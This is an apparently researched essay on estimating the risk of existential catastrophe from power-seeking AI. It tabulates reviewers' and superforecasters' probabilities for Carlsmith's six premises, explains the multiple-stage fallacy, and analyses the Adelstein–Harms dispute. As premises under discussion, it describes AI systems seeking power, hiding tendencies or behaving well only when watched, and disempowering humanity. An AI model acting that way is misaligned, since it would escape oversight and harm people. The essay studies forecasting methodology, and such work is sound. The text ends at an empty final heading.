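| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | – | – | 77% | Over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
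| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
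| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | Over 99% | 50% | – | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Under 0.0005% | Under 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The highest total is almost four million times the lowest. The median is just under 3% and the mean is about 17%. Soares merged several premises, partly because he thought the argument should list what has to go right for humanity to survive. Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* but estimated all six premises.

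Thorstad, a philosopher, and Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave 75% and 77% to the premise about timelines, so they would gain little from arguing about it. Both gave 98% to the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Yet the product of Kokotajlo's six probabilities is about two million times Thorstad's. Kokotajlo's answer is 4.5 times Thorstad's on incentives and 3 times on high-impact failures, but 750 times on alignment difficulty and 190 times on disempowerment. Those last two differences alone multiply to a factor of more than 140,000.

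Each of the large ratios corresponds to an argument. Thorstad wanted a better case for instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would nearly all have reason to seek power. His paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results that bear on this idea. He also doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. Kokotajlo thought alignment would probably be hard, saw many ways for the world to get no useful warning shots, and expected a system that had already done a trillion dollars of damage to go on to take over. Evidence about whether trained systems seek power would bear directly on their disagreement, but another year of progress on AI capabilities might not unless it also provided such evidence.

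Garfinkel's disagreement with Carlsmith is spread more evenly across the premises. His total is about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's, although the two differ by no more than a factor of 2.7 on any one premise. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form that reviewers filled in, Garfinkel calls the third premise the most important point of disagreement. If he adopted Carlsmith's 40% for it and kept his other answers, his total would rise only from 0.4% to 1.1%. The rest of the gap comes from his being a little more optimistic on almost every premise, so no single experiment or argument is likely to close it.

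Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both gave an overall probability of 2%, so a survey that asked only for that number would miss their disagreement. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that anyone could build APS systems by 2070, but that if developers built them and alignment proved difficult, a trillion-dollar failure was 95% likely. The anonymous reviewer put these two probabilities at 90% and 10%. Wallace should therefore become far more worried if APS systems arrive soon, whereas the anonymous reviewer already expected them and should worry more if warning shots come and nobody reacts.

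These comparisons are inexact because, as the reviews show, not everyone understood the premises in the same way. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted Carlsmith's answers to the second, third and fourth premises, but wrote that the steps became less useful to him from the third onwards. Most of his 40% for alignment difficulty was for systems that are subtly misaligned, rather than systems that deceive people for decades. His 20% for disempowerment mostly counted disempowerment that would be catastrophic. Had he also counted subtler forms, he would have given a lower number for the last premise. For example, 40% for disempowerment and 25% for the last premise would have given the same total as his 20% and 50%. So his 20% is lower than Carlsmith's 40% partly because he doubted whether losing power to AI systems would be so bad.

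Garfinkel had trouble separating the fourth premise from the fifth. A trillion dollars of damage might mean a financial crash, a pandemic, a costly policy or the collapse of a large company, and some of these would be much more worrying signs than others. He would have preferred to skip the fourth premise and estimate disempowerment directly.

The second anonymous reviewer may have misread the last premise. Taken literally, an answer far below 0.1% means that permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly everyone would almost certainly not be an existential catastrophe. The reviewer may believe that, or may have forgotten to assume that the disempowerment had already happened. Ines would have made the same mistake if she had judged each of her premises on its own.

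### Twenty-one superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a second review by superforecasters. In September 2022, 21 of them answered the questions on their own. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. It then posted the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge each other's reasoning and revise their numbers. Some who had not taken part in the first round added forecasts. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

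| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six numbers above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
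| Overall probability | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Their overall median of 1% doesn't show this, and could be mistaken for doubt that advanced AI will arrive or be difficult to control. Multiplying the first four answers gives the probability that the first three premises are true and power-seeking AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. This is about 14% with Carlsmith's numbers and about 10% with the superforecasters' final medians.

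Carlsmith and the superforecasters diverge on the last two premises. His estimates for these multiply to 38%, and theirs to 2%. Most superforecasters evidently expected humanity to survive an AI disaster that did around a trillion dollars of damage, and to do so without losing power. A warning that AI could do enormous damage would be unlikely to change their minds, since they already gave that a substantial probability.

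The sixth premise is mostly about ethics, and skill at predicting elections or wars doesn't obviously help a person decide whether a future run by AI systems would be a tragedy. In the first round, nine of the 20 superforecasters who gave a usable number said 95% or more, and seven said 20% or less. Only four gave answers in between, where the median of 76.5% lies. Some of the low answers could have come from people who didn't assume the earlier premises. If the final median had been Carlsmith's 95% instead of 40%, the product would still have been only about 0.5%, so most of the disagreement would remain. The exercise made Carlsmith somewhat less sure of his own view, but he did not move far towards the superforecasters, because he hadn't found their written arguments persuasive, was unsure how far to trust their record on questions this distant, and saw less reason to defer to them on a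 moral question.

The last two rows of the table look like an arithmetic mistake, but they aren't. The median of each column of answers can come from a different person, so multiplying the medians may produce a number that describes nobody. Imagine three forecasters and two premises:

| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Boris | 20% | 80% | 16% |
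| Chloe | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Median | 80% | 80% | 16% |

The medians multiply to 64%, but the median product is 16%. If Chloe changes both of her answers to 20%, both medians become 20% and multiply to 4%, while the median product stays at 16%. Multiplying medians can therefore overstate or understate the typical forecaster's probability. The two figures would be sure to match if the forecasters ranked in the same order on every premise, with the same person always in the middle. But the order of the reviewers and superforecasters varied greatly between premises. Wallace, for instance, gave the lowest answer of the twelve reviewers on timelines and the highest explicit answer on high-impact failures.

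The superforecasters' numbers showed both kinds of discrepancy. In the first round, the product of the medians was 0.9%, about three times the overall median of 0.3%. After the discussion, the product was 0.2%, about a fifth of the overall median of 1%. Readers might therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the group had become more worried, depending on whether they saw only the premises or only the overall estimates. Because new forecasters had joined, the medians alone can't show how much any individual changed. It is safer to multiply each person's own answers first and then take the median, as in the Ana, Boris and Chloe example.

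The superforecasters also answered some shorter questions. Their final median was 40% for AGI existing by 2070. Assuming that it did, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause human extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, twelve times the product of the six medians. This gap can't be attributed to the number of steps, because the questions also differ in content. The shorter question allows another 130 years for the catastrophe and leaves out the condition of a trillion dollars of damage. It also uses a different definition of advanced AI, which superforecasters thought half as likely to be met by 2070 as the definition of an APS system.

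### Products and stated totals

For eleven of the twelve reviewers, the stated total equals or is close to the product of their answers. They may have just multiplied, which is a simpler explanation than agreement between the two methods. Garfinkel wrote that his answers "imply" 0.4%, and Aschenbrenner listed his three differences from Carlsmith and worked out what followed from them. If a reviewer calculated the total from the premises, it can't be used to check them.

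The form encouraged this by displaying all of Carlsmith's numbers, and their product of about 5%, after asking for the six probabilities but before asking for an overall one. It also gave the low end of his range as about 0.1%, whereas the later version of the report has about 1%. Getting an independent overall estimate would have required asking for it before the reviewers read the report. Reviewers could also have anchored on Carlsmith's answers to the individual premises. Besides Aschenbrenner, three reviewers gave exactly Carlsmith's 80% for incentives, but 80% is a common round number, so they may simply have agreed with him.

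At least one reader, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, estimated the premises without looking at Carlsmith's answers. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, then raised it to about 4% after deciding that he had underestimated the fourth premise. So a reader could arrive near Carlsmith's 5% without copying it. But Shah had still read the argument and used its six steps, and his result is therefore little help in judging whether those steps push people towards low totals.

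Kokotajlo is the exception among the reviewers. His answers multiply to 44%, but his stated probability is 65%. In the discussion of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he explains that his real view is more pessimistic than the product for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. Raising his average answer from about 87% to about 93% would close the gap. Either estimate could therefore be the better one without any individual answer looking wrong.

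Two other people in the same discussion calculated totals lower than they had expected. Garfinkel was surprised that his total was 0.4% and would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". He thought the number of steps might have lowered his answer, even if the catastrophe really does require all of them. Another reader, who admitted to being "hopelessly anchored" on the report, calculated about 50% after expecting something like 65% to 85%. These three cases are some evidence that multiplying lowers people's numbers, but the sample is small, and people whose totals matched their expectations had less reason to comment. The cases also don't show which number was closer to the truth.

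Good Judgment's survey of the superforecasters added a question about the concern that multiplying probabilities biases estimates downwards. It asked whether the forecaster's product differed significantly from a direct estimate, and in which direction. This was an improvement on the earlier form, but the forecasters answered it after working through the premises. Someone who has just calculated 0.3% may struggle to recall what would have seemed reasonable an hour earlier. They also knew from the question which bias to look for.

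Their stated totals are easier to check. In the first round, 13 of the 21 gave a total that matches the product of their answers, allowing for rounding. Three others gave answers too incomplete or vague to compare, and one submitted two sets of forecasts under different definitions, so Carlsmith averaged the two sets. The remaining four had a clear mismatch. Three of them stated a total higher than the product, and the other stated a total of 12% when the product was 16%.

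The two superforecasters whose overall probabilities differed most from the product of their six answers may have forgotten, when estimating the later premises, to assume that the earlier ones had come true. One gave 5% for disempowerment, 6% for catastrophe and 5% overall, although the six answers multiply to 0.007%. The other gave 15%, 10% and 15%, with a product of 0.4%. Both overall figures are identical to the person's answer for disempowerment. If they did make this mistake, their overall figures are closer than the products to what they believed. Such answers would also lower the group's median for disempowerment, the premise on which the superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith. An interviewer could catch the error by asking each person to describe the imagined world, with its misaligned AI systems and trillion-dollar losses, before giving the next number.

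### If the first two premises are true

A claim-by-claim estimate gives readers a rough way to update the total when they learn more about one of the claims. For example, someone in late 2026 might look at existing AI systems and the effort going into building better ones, and decide that Carlsmith's first two premises are true. They would then multiply only the other four probabilities, 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, and get about 10%, almost twice his original figure.

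The same calculation affects the others very differently:

| Estimate | Product of all premises | With premises 1 and 2 true |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 63% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Anonymous 1 | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Wallace (no answer to premise 6) | 1.7% | 21% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Superforecasters' final medians | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.0001% |

Most of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the first two premises as true. Wallace's estimate would rise more than twelvefold and pass Carlsmith's, while the estimate of the anonymous reviewer who also said 2% would rise to only 5%. The superforecasters' estimate would barely change, because they already expected both premises to come true. Thorstad's would rise almost sevenfold but stay below one in 600,000.

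The exercise is only an illustration, because anyone who learns that APS systems exist will also learn when they arrived and what they are like. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty covers every way the first two premises could come true by 2070, including a late arrival after decades of safety research. He was counting on some of that time when he wrote that "50 years is a long time to make progress". For example, suppose his 40% was an average of 50% for an early arrival and 30% for a late one, with both equally likely. Learning that the systems had arrived early would then raise the probability of the third premise to 50% and the total to about 12%. An early arrival should also raise the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises, because it leaves more years before 2070 for things to go wrong.

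Other evidence could lower the total. Once people can build APS systems, they can test them, and the tests might show that ordinary training removes most tendencies to seek power. The probability of the third premise should then be below 40%. If the tests showed that systems were hiding such tendencies, it should be above 40%. New evidence about the first premise may therefore require new estimates for all the later ones.

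Two reviewers gave reasons that link the premises, so changing one estimate would change others. Aschenbrenner calculated that adopting Carlsmith's timelines alone would raise his total from 0.5% to 1.3%. But he also wrote that his longer timelines were an important part of his optimism about alignment, because he expected APS systems to appear well after other very capable AI, when people would have better tools and more experience. If APS systems came sooner, he would lose part of his reason for the later answers too. Wallace linked the premises even more closely. He suspected that nobody would learn how to build an APS system without coming to understand its goals, and he doubted that its makers would teach it goals through anything as crude as training data. If developers built one through training data and still didn't understand its goals, that would confirm his first premise and remove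 his main reason for giving the third only 30%. His updated figure should then be well above 21%.

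## The multiple-stage objection to multiplying probabilities

Kokotajlo's six answers multiplied to 44%, but he stood by his estimate of 65% and cited the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky described this fallacy in a Facebook post in early 2016, arguing that people can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and multiplying their probabilities.

Yudkowsky's example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote his post, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers left him a 25% chance of passing the other two, which were collecting enough delegates and winning the party convention. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave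 him 74%. Yudkowsky calculated that this implied roughly 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention. He added that without a market to support them, those two figures would have sounded wildly overconfident.

Yudkowsky blames three faults. People fail to update on the earlier stages when they judge the later ones, they avoid probabilities near 100%, and they treat stages as required when the outcome could happen without them. Ines's chain, which left out the pathogen, had the third fault. Yudkowsky doesn't think that fault mattered much in Silver's case. The other two can distort an estimate even when every stage is required.

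### Failing to update on earlier stages

Suppose a catastrophe requires six stages, and their probabilities depend on something nobody knows yet, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI. In a "hard" world each stage has a 90% chance, and in an "easy" world each has a 10% chance. An expert considers the two worlds equally likely. If an interviewer asks about any one stage by itself, the expert should say 50%, the average of 90% and 10%. Multiplying six such answers gives 1.6%, the same as in Silver's forecast.

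The probability of all six stages is 0.9^6, or 53%, in the hard world and one in a million in the easy world. The true probability is the average of the two, about 27%, which is 17 times the expert's product.

The chain rule gives the same 27% if the expert uses the right conditional probabilities:

| Stage | Chance of being in the hard world, given the earlier stages | Chance of this stage, given the earlier stages | Running product |
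|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89% | 36% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% | 33% |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 90% | 30% |
| 6 | Nearly 100% | 90% | 27% |

Most of the change comes after the first stage. Once that stage has happened, the hard world is nine times as likely as the easy one, so the expert should expect most of the remaining stages to happen too.

Experts who know this rule may still update too little. Yudkowsky suspects that people learn much less from imagining that Trump has won four stages than from watching him do it. If the expert in the example raised the five later answers from 50% to only 70%, all the answers would be conditional, but the product would be 8%, less than a third of the correct figure.

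The example Yudkowsky criticized most harshly was Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed about 30 things that could go wrong. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that, by Kaufman's numbers, a person had only about a 3% chance of being frozen properly and staying frozen. If that did happen, one reason might be that cryonics had grown into a large and successful industry, which would make somebody more likely to develop the technology for revival. Most of Kaufman's later probabilities of failure should then be lower.

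Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional. He had left out other routes to revival because he thought them much less likely, and he objected to the hint that he wanted cryonics to fail. He also wanted more examples of such estimates, and evidence of whether they had been useful, before anyone called the method a fallacy. Yudkowsky doesn't identify a wrong number in Kaufman's list, so readers can't tell from his post whether there was an error or how large it was. The commenter's argument is more useful because the commenter names a possible cause and the probabilities it would change.

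Updating on earlier stages can also lower the later probabilities. Carlsmith thought that AI failures might frighten people into fixing the problem. An expert who forgot this when estimating the chance that AI systems would go on to take over would get a product that was too high. Failing to update makes the product too low only when the stages tend to happen together. Many stages in arguments about AI risk probably do, because careless developers or a very hard technical problem would make several of them more likely. But this has to be argued for each pair of stages.

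### Avoiding probabilities near 100%

Suppose now that the expert updates correctly and that each of the six stages really has a 95% chance, given the earlier ones. The probability of all six is 74%. An expert who never goes above 80% would calculate 26%, and adding stages would make the error worse:

| Number of stages | Probability needed at each stage for a total of 74% | Total if the expert says 80% each time | Total if the expert says 90% each time |
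|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 51% | 73% |
| 6 | 95% | 26% | 53% |
| 10 | 97% | 11% | 35% |
| 20 | 98.5% | 1% | 12% |

An expert who gives each of twenty stages an 80% probability seems modest at every step, but multiplying the probabilities implies about 99% confidence that the event won't happen. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this mistake, because they have learned to distrust anyone who claims to be 90% sure. He adds that sceptics who want a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

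One commenter saw no particular evidence that this happens often, and worried more about people who are too confident in crude models. Another answered that the two problems can occur together, since having too little confidence in each stage makes people overconfident that the outcome won't happen. The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky gives no data on how common the problem is.

Avoiding extreme probabilities can also make an estimate too high. If two stages each have a 1% chance, the probability of both is 0.01%. Someone who never gives a probability below 10% would calculate 1%, which is 100 times too high. The habit therefore lowers estimates when the stages are likely and raises them when the stages are unlikely. Determining whether it has raised or lowered an estimate of AI risk requires knowing roughly how likely the stages are, and the experts disagree about that.

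### What Silver's failed forecast can show

Trump won the nomination, which counts against Silver's 2%, but not decisively. If a forecaster is well calibrated, one in fifty of the events they give a 2% chance will happen. Yudkowsky also picked this forecast when it was already going wrong. A fair test of the method would need many forecasts made in stages, including those that gave a low probability to events that didn't happen. Yudkowsky allows that a low estimate in 2015 may not have been crazy.

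The number may also have been low for reasons unrelated to the stages. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes a later statement by Silver, made about six months before he declared that Trump would win, that the odds were "higher than 0 but (considerably) less than 20 percent". So he was still sceptical when he gave a single rough range. That range allows for numbers several times higher than 2%, which would fit Yudkowsky's view that the stages had pulled the estimate down, but a few more months of strong polls for Trump would also explain a higher number.

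Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* gives a different explanation. It says analysts had committed themselves to "The Party Decides", the theory that party insiders largely settle who becomes the nominee, and so found it hard to accept what the polls showed about public opinion. The same site's *Did data journalism lose* says that FiveThirtyEight, Silver's publication, committed itself to a wrong path with the six stages, but concedes that in July 2015 it was possible that Trump's success would be brief.

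A mistaken theory and a failure to update could easily have worked together. If insiders controlled the nomination, Trump would probably fail at some stage, and if they didn't, he had a good chance of passing each one. The theory played the same role as the hard and easy worlds in the earlier example. Each stage Trump passed was evidence that insiders had less power than Silver thought, so his chances at the remaining stages should have risen. Silver would have had to allow for the theory only once in a direct estimate, but his belief in it could lower all six answers in the six-stage version.

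Silver could have checked the 50% answers in August 2015 by applying them to every candidate. Seventeen prominent candidates were running, and one of them was almost certain to be nominated, but if each had six stages at 50%, their chances would add up to only 27%. Assigning 50% to each stage is therefore not a neutral assumption for a candidate about whom one knows nothing. Equal chances would have been about 6% each, three times what Silver gave Trump, who was leading the polls. Silver may have had good reasons to put Trump below the average candidate, but the 50% answers made that judgement hard to see.

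### In defence of multiplying

The chain rule is exact, so multiplying probabilities isn't itself a mistake. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky's name for the fallacy obscures this, because it could refer either to splitting an event into stages or to the mistakes people make when they do. Critics can then treat a list of stages as an error in itself. Yudkowsky encourages this by saying he has never reasoned in this style and doesn't recommend it. The three faults he identifies don't justify such broad advice, because people can correct each of them without giving up the method.

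Another commenter quoted a former participant in the Good Judgement Project, a large research programme in which volunteers forecast world events. The participant recalled that the best forecasters split events into stages "all the time" and that nobody thought it inaccurate. This is one person's memory, and it doesn't show that those forecasters would have done worse without stages. The forecasters also found out within months or a few years whether they had been right, so they could learn to stop saying 80% when they should have said 95%, whereas nobody estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe gets that kind of correction.

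Carlsmith, whose critics often accuse him of the fallacy, agreed that the number of steps in his argument raises a real question. But he pointed out that a direct estimate can hide how many conditions an outcome needs. For example, suppose a couple hope to move abroad by September, but first they each need a job offer, one of them needs a visa, and they have to sell their house. If each of these four things has an 80% chance given the ones before it, they have a 41% chance of moving on time. A friend who estimates the chance directly, without considering each condition, might well say 70%.

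Someone who gives a direct estimate could make any of the mistakes Yudkowsky describes without anyone noticing. If they say 5% for an AI catastrophe, they may have run through several stages in their head, judged each one separately and avoided strong opinions about any of them. If they had written the stages down, other people could have found the error.

### The dispute over a 2.6% estimate

In early 2026 the objection came up again over an estimate by Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, and disagreed with their near certainty. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, wrote a long reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

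Adelstein had listed five things that could prevent misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone. He estimated each one on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
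| AI does something alarming and people shut it down in time | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Adelstein expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. In a passage that Harms quotes, he agrees that people can make almost anything sound improbable by adding stages and being falsely modest about each. But he says that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply, and that he had explicitly assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. He contrasts his case with Silver's forecast, in which a candidate who had passed three stages would very likely pass the rest.

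Harms accepts that Adelstein avoided the most obvious mistakes but accuses him of all three faults. His best evidence is that Adelstein counts some reasons for hope twice. Adelstein expects more sophisticated methods to work partly because developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards wanted behaviour. But at that stage he should be assuming that ordinary training, including reinforcement learning, has already failed. Harms sees another repetition in Adelstein's hope that developers will train AI in many environments so that its friendliness carries over to new situations.

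Harms spent much of his reply on the weaknesses of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the term Adelstein had used. A commenter thought Harms had taken the term too literally and that Adelstein meant present-day methods in general. Harms conceded that part of his criticism might therefore fail. But this reading strengthens the charge of double counting. If the second row of the table covers all present-day methods, the third has to rely on new ones, yet several of the methods Adelstein lists in the third row already exist.

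Harms doesn't calculate how much the double counting matters. If Adelstein lowered his probability that more sophisticated methods would work from 70% to 40%, and his probability of a timely shutdown from 60% to 40%, the total would triple from 2.6% to about 8%. That is still far below the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. There is also an argument for raising both numbers, because if ordinary training failed visibly, companies might put more effort into safety research and governments might be readier to step in. Harms shows that Adelstein's answers need more work, but not that the correct total is high.

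The charge about missing routes is partly a matter of definition. Adelstein's 2.6% covers only misaligned AI, and he gives about 8% to catastrophes caused by people using AI, so the 2.6% alone badly understates his overall worry about AI. Harms lists other possibilities that fit the five safeguards poorly. One dangerous system might seize power even if nearly all the others were safe, or people might gradually lose influence to AI systems that outcompete them.

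On avoiding strong probabilities, Harms objects to Adelstein's remark that many steps are considerably uncertain on "the outside view", which judges them by general plausibility rather than by their details. Harms shows where this could lead by dividing the next hundred years into single years. Someone who knows nothing about 2093 might find a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in any given year reasonable, but over a hundred years this implies a 63% chance of catastrophe. An estimate made this way depends mostly on how many pieces the forecaster divides the problem into.

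Harms then makes a similar argument. He writes that for a shutdown to save humanity, AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He quotes Adelstein's remark that five events with an 80% chance each all happen only about a third of the time, and calls Adelstein's 60% insanely overconfident. But these five steps are linked too, since people frightened enough to unite against AI would probably also be more willing to ban it. His list shows that a shutdown requires several things, but the 80% figures are no better founded than the ones he criticises.

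A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* argued that if the catastrophe requires several conditions, the failure of any one would prevent it, so there are several routes to safety. This is true of Adelstein's table as a whole, but it doesn't answer Harms, because each route to safety can have several requirements of its own.

Some of the argument was about the word "confidence". Harms called Adelstein more extreme in his confidence than the average expert, and a reader replied that 2.6% is close to the 5% median in the survey of AI researchers. Another reader pointed out that people often call a forecast overconfident when it is far from what one would expect before seeing any evidence, even if it is close to 50%. For instance, giving an obscure blogger a 55% chance of winning the next presidential election would be absurdly overconfident. By the same reasoning, neither 50%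 nor 80% is automatically the cautious answer for a stage in an argument about AI.

Liron Shapira, host of the debate show Doom Debates, challenged Adelstein on the same grounds in the February 2026 episode *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*. In a comment on Harms's post, Shapira wrote that he had warned Adelstein about the fallacy but hadn't been able to pin down the problem with the stages as Harms did. Harms found it by comparing the reasons given for one stage with the assumptions of the next.

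Harms would replace the five stages with two. The first is that humanity might not build superintelligent AI, perhaps because of an early scare. The second is that things might still be fine if it does. Using two stages would leave less room for double counting and for answering 70% out of habit, but it would also hide much of what the two men disagree about. Harms could identify Adelstein's faith in ordinary training as the disagreement hardest to resolve because Adelstein had given it a separate probability.

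### Safeguards

An expert can guard against weak updating by explaining how the earlier stages came about before estimating the next one. Adelstein, for example, could describe why ordinary training had failed, perhaps because AI systems had learned to behave well only when watched. He could then drop every reason for optimism that this failure had disproved, and ask whether the same cause would make the more sophisticated methods fail too. If several explanations are plausible, he can estimate the rest of the chain separately for each, as with the hard and easy worlds.

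An interviewer can also check an expert's answers by combining neighbouring stages into one question. Adelstein's answers imply a 9% chance that, if somebody builds superintelligent AI, neither ordinary training nor more sophisticated methods would make it safe. An interviewer could ask him for that probability directly. If he said 20% and kept his other answers, his total would be 5.8% instead of 2.6%. Grouping the stages differently doesn't change the facts about AI, so a large change in the total would mean that at least one of his answers was wrong.

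The expert should also give a direct estimate before seeing the stages. Suppose that estimate is 50%, and the expert then gives each of six stages 80%, which multiplies to 26%. To reach 50%, the six answers would have to average about 89%. The expert can go through the stages and ask how each could fail. If the expert can describe how a stage could fail, the 80% may be right. If 80% only seemed like a sensible answer, it should probably be higher. If every 80% has a good reason behind it, and no route outside the chain makes up the difference, the expert should lower the direct estimate.

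## Other ways of dividing the same risk

Carlsmith checked his argument in an appendix to his report by reducing its six premises to three. He gives a 65% probability to APS systems becoming possible and affordable by 2070, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and 20% to unsafe ones then disempowering people on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the six-premise version. The second of these probabilities was 40% in the longer version. He lowered it because the shorter version doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems, and without them an unsafe system is less likely to look attractive.

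The short version shouldn't give the lower number, because its three premises are true whenever all six are. The discrepancy is harmless, since changing the 20% to 23% would remove it, and he rounds both products to 5%.

Carlsmith also reworded both versions so that the premises describe ways of avoiding catastrophe. In the short version, he gives a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. If somebody can, he gives a 65% chance that making them safe isn't so hard, and if it is hard, an 80% chance that no catastrophe follows. Together, these estimates imply about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

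The agreement between the versions is a weak test. Each positive answer is 100% minus the matching negative one, so the totals had to agree, and he deliberately kept the long and short versions consistent. He doubts that the exercise reduces framing effects much, partly because he had got used to thinking in six premises. A stronger test would give each version to different people who hadn't seen the others.

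Soares answered both negative versions without forcing them to agree. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the short version's three premises multiply to 77% and the long version's six to 69%. Part of the gap arises because he gave 95% to the short version's last premise, but also 95% to each of the two premises that cover the same ground in the long version. He had guessed beforehand that the long version would give a lower number, so the result may partly reflect what he expected.

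### What has to go right

Soares's larger objection is that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires many things to happen, when survival does too. People who want to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, which multiplies to 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Soares notes that Carlsmith's 5% falls between these figures and worries that the format produced it. The overlap is weak evidence for this, because Carlsmith's six answers ranged from 40% to 95% and many honest estimates would fall in the same range as his 5%.

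The positive wording doesn't answer the objection, since any one of its premises is enough for safety. Someone who gave each of six ways to be safe a 50% chance would put survival at 98%. Soares wants a list of things that must all go right. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that works on alignment competently. Soares's illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions would leave a 22.5% chance of survival.

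Carlsmith replied that this result depends mostly on whether survival requires all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years' warning, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If people had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition was missing, the overall chance of survival would be 46%, about twice the original figure.

In the same exchange, Carlsmith argues that each argument has a "true conjunctiveness", which a good division should match. For example, the prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them comes true only if several unlikely things happen. If one hidden factor drives several steps, he would make that factor a premise. In Silver's forecast, that factor might have been whether Trump was an effective campaigner. Soares agrees that some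 outcomes have many requirements and others can come about in many ways, but he thinks survival has many requirements. They therefore disagree about AI, and no rule about the number of premises can settle that.

Lifland, whose answers to the six premises multiplied to 30%, has a related complaint. He thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to imagine one particular system or group of systems taking over and to forget how many other developers could deploy such systems later. If safety requires stopping all of them, very high probabilities may be right for some premises, but people will hesitate to give them. He would instead ask how likely humanity is to reach a "win condition", a board game term for a position from which a player is confident of winning. Here, it means a state in which nobody will deploy AI systems that take over. One such state might combine an agreement to slow AI development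 with safer AI systems that watch for dangerous ones.

Carlsmith answered that the chance of a good future depends on much that his report leaves out, such as people misusing obedient AI. Lifland agreed but replied that the world can be stable enough to prevent catastrophe without being ideal. His question also needs a third possible answer, that by 2070 humanity has neither suffered a catastrophe nor reached safety. If someone gives 20% to catastrophe, 30% to safety and 50% to neither, subtracting the chance of safety from 100% gives 70%, far more than the 20% they gave to catastrophe by that date.

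### Four ways to survive

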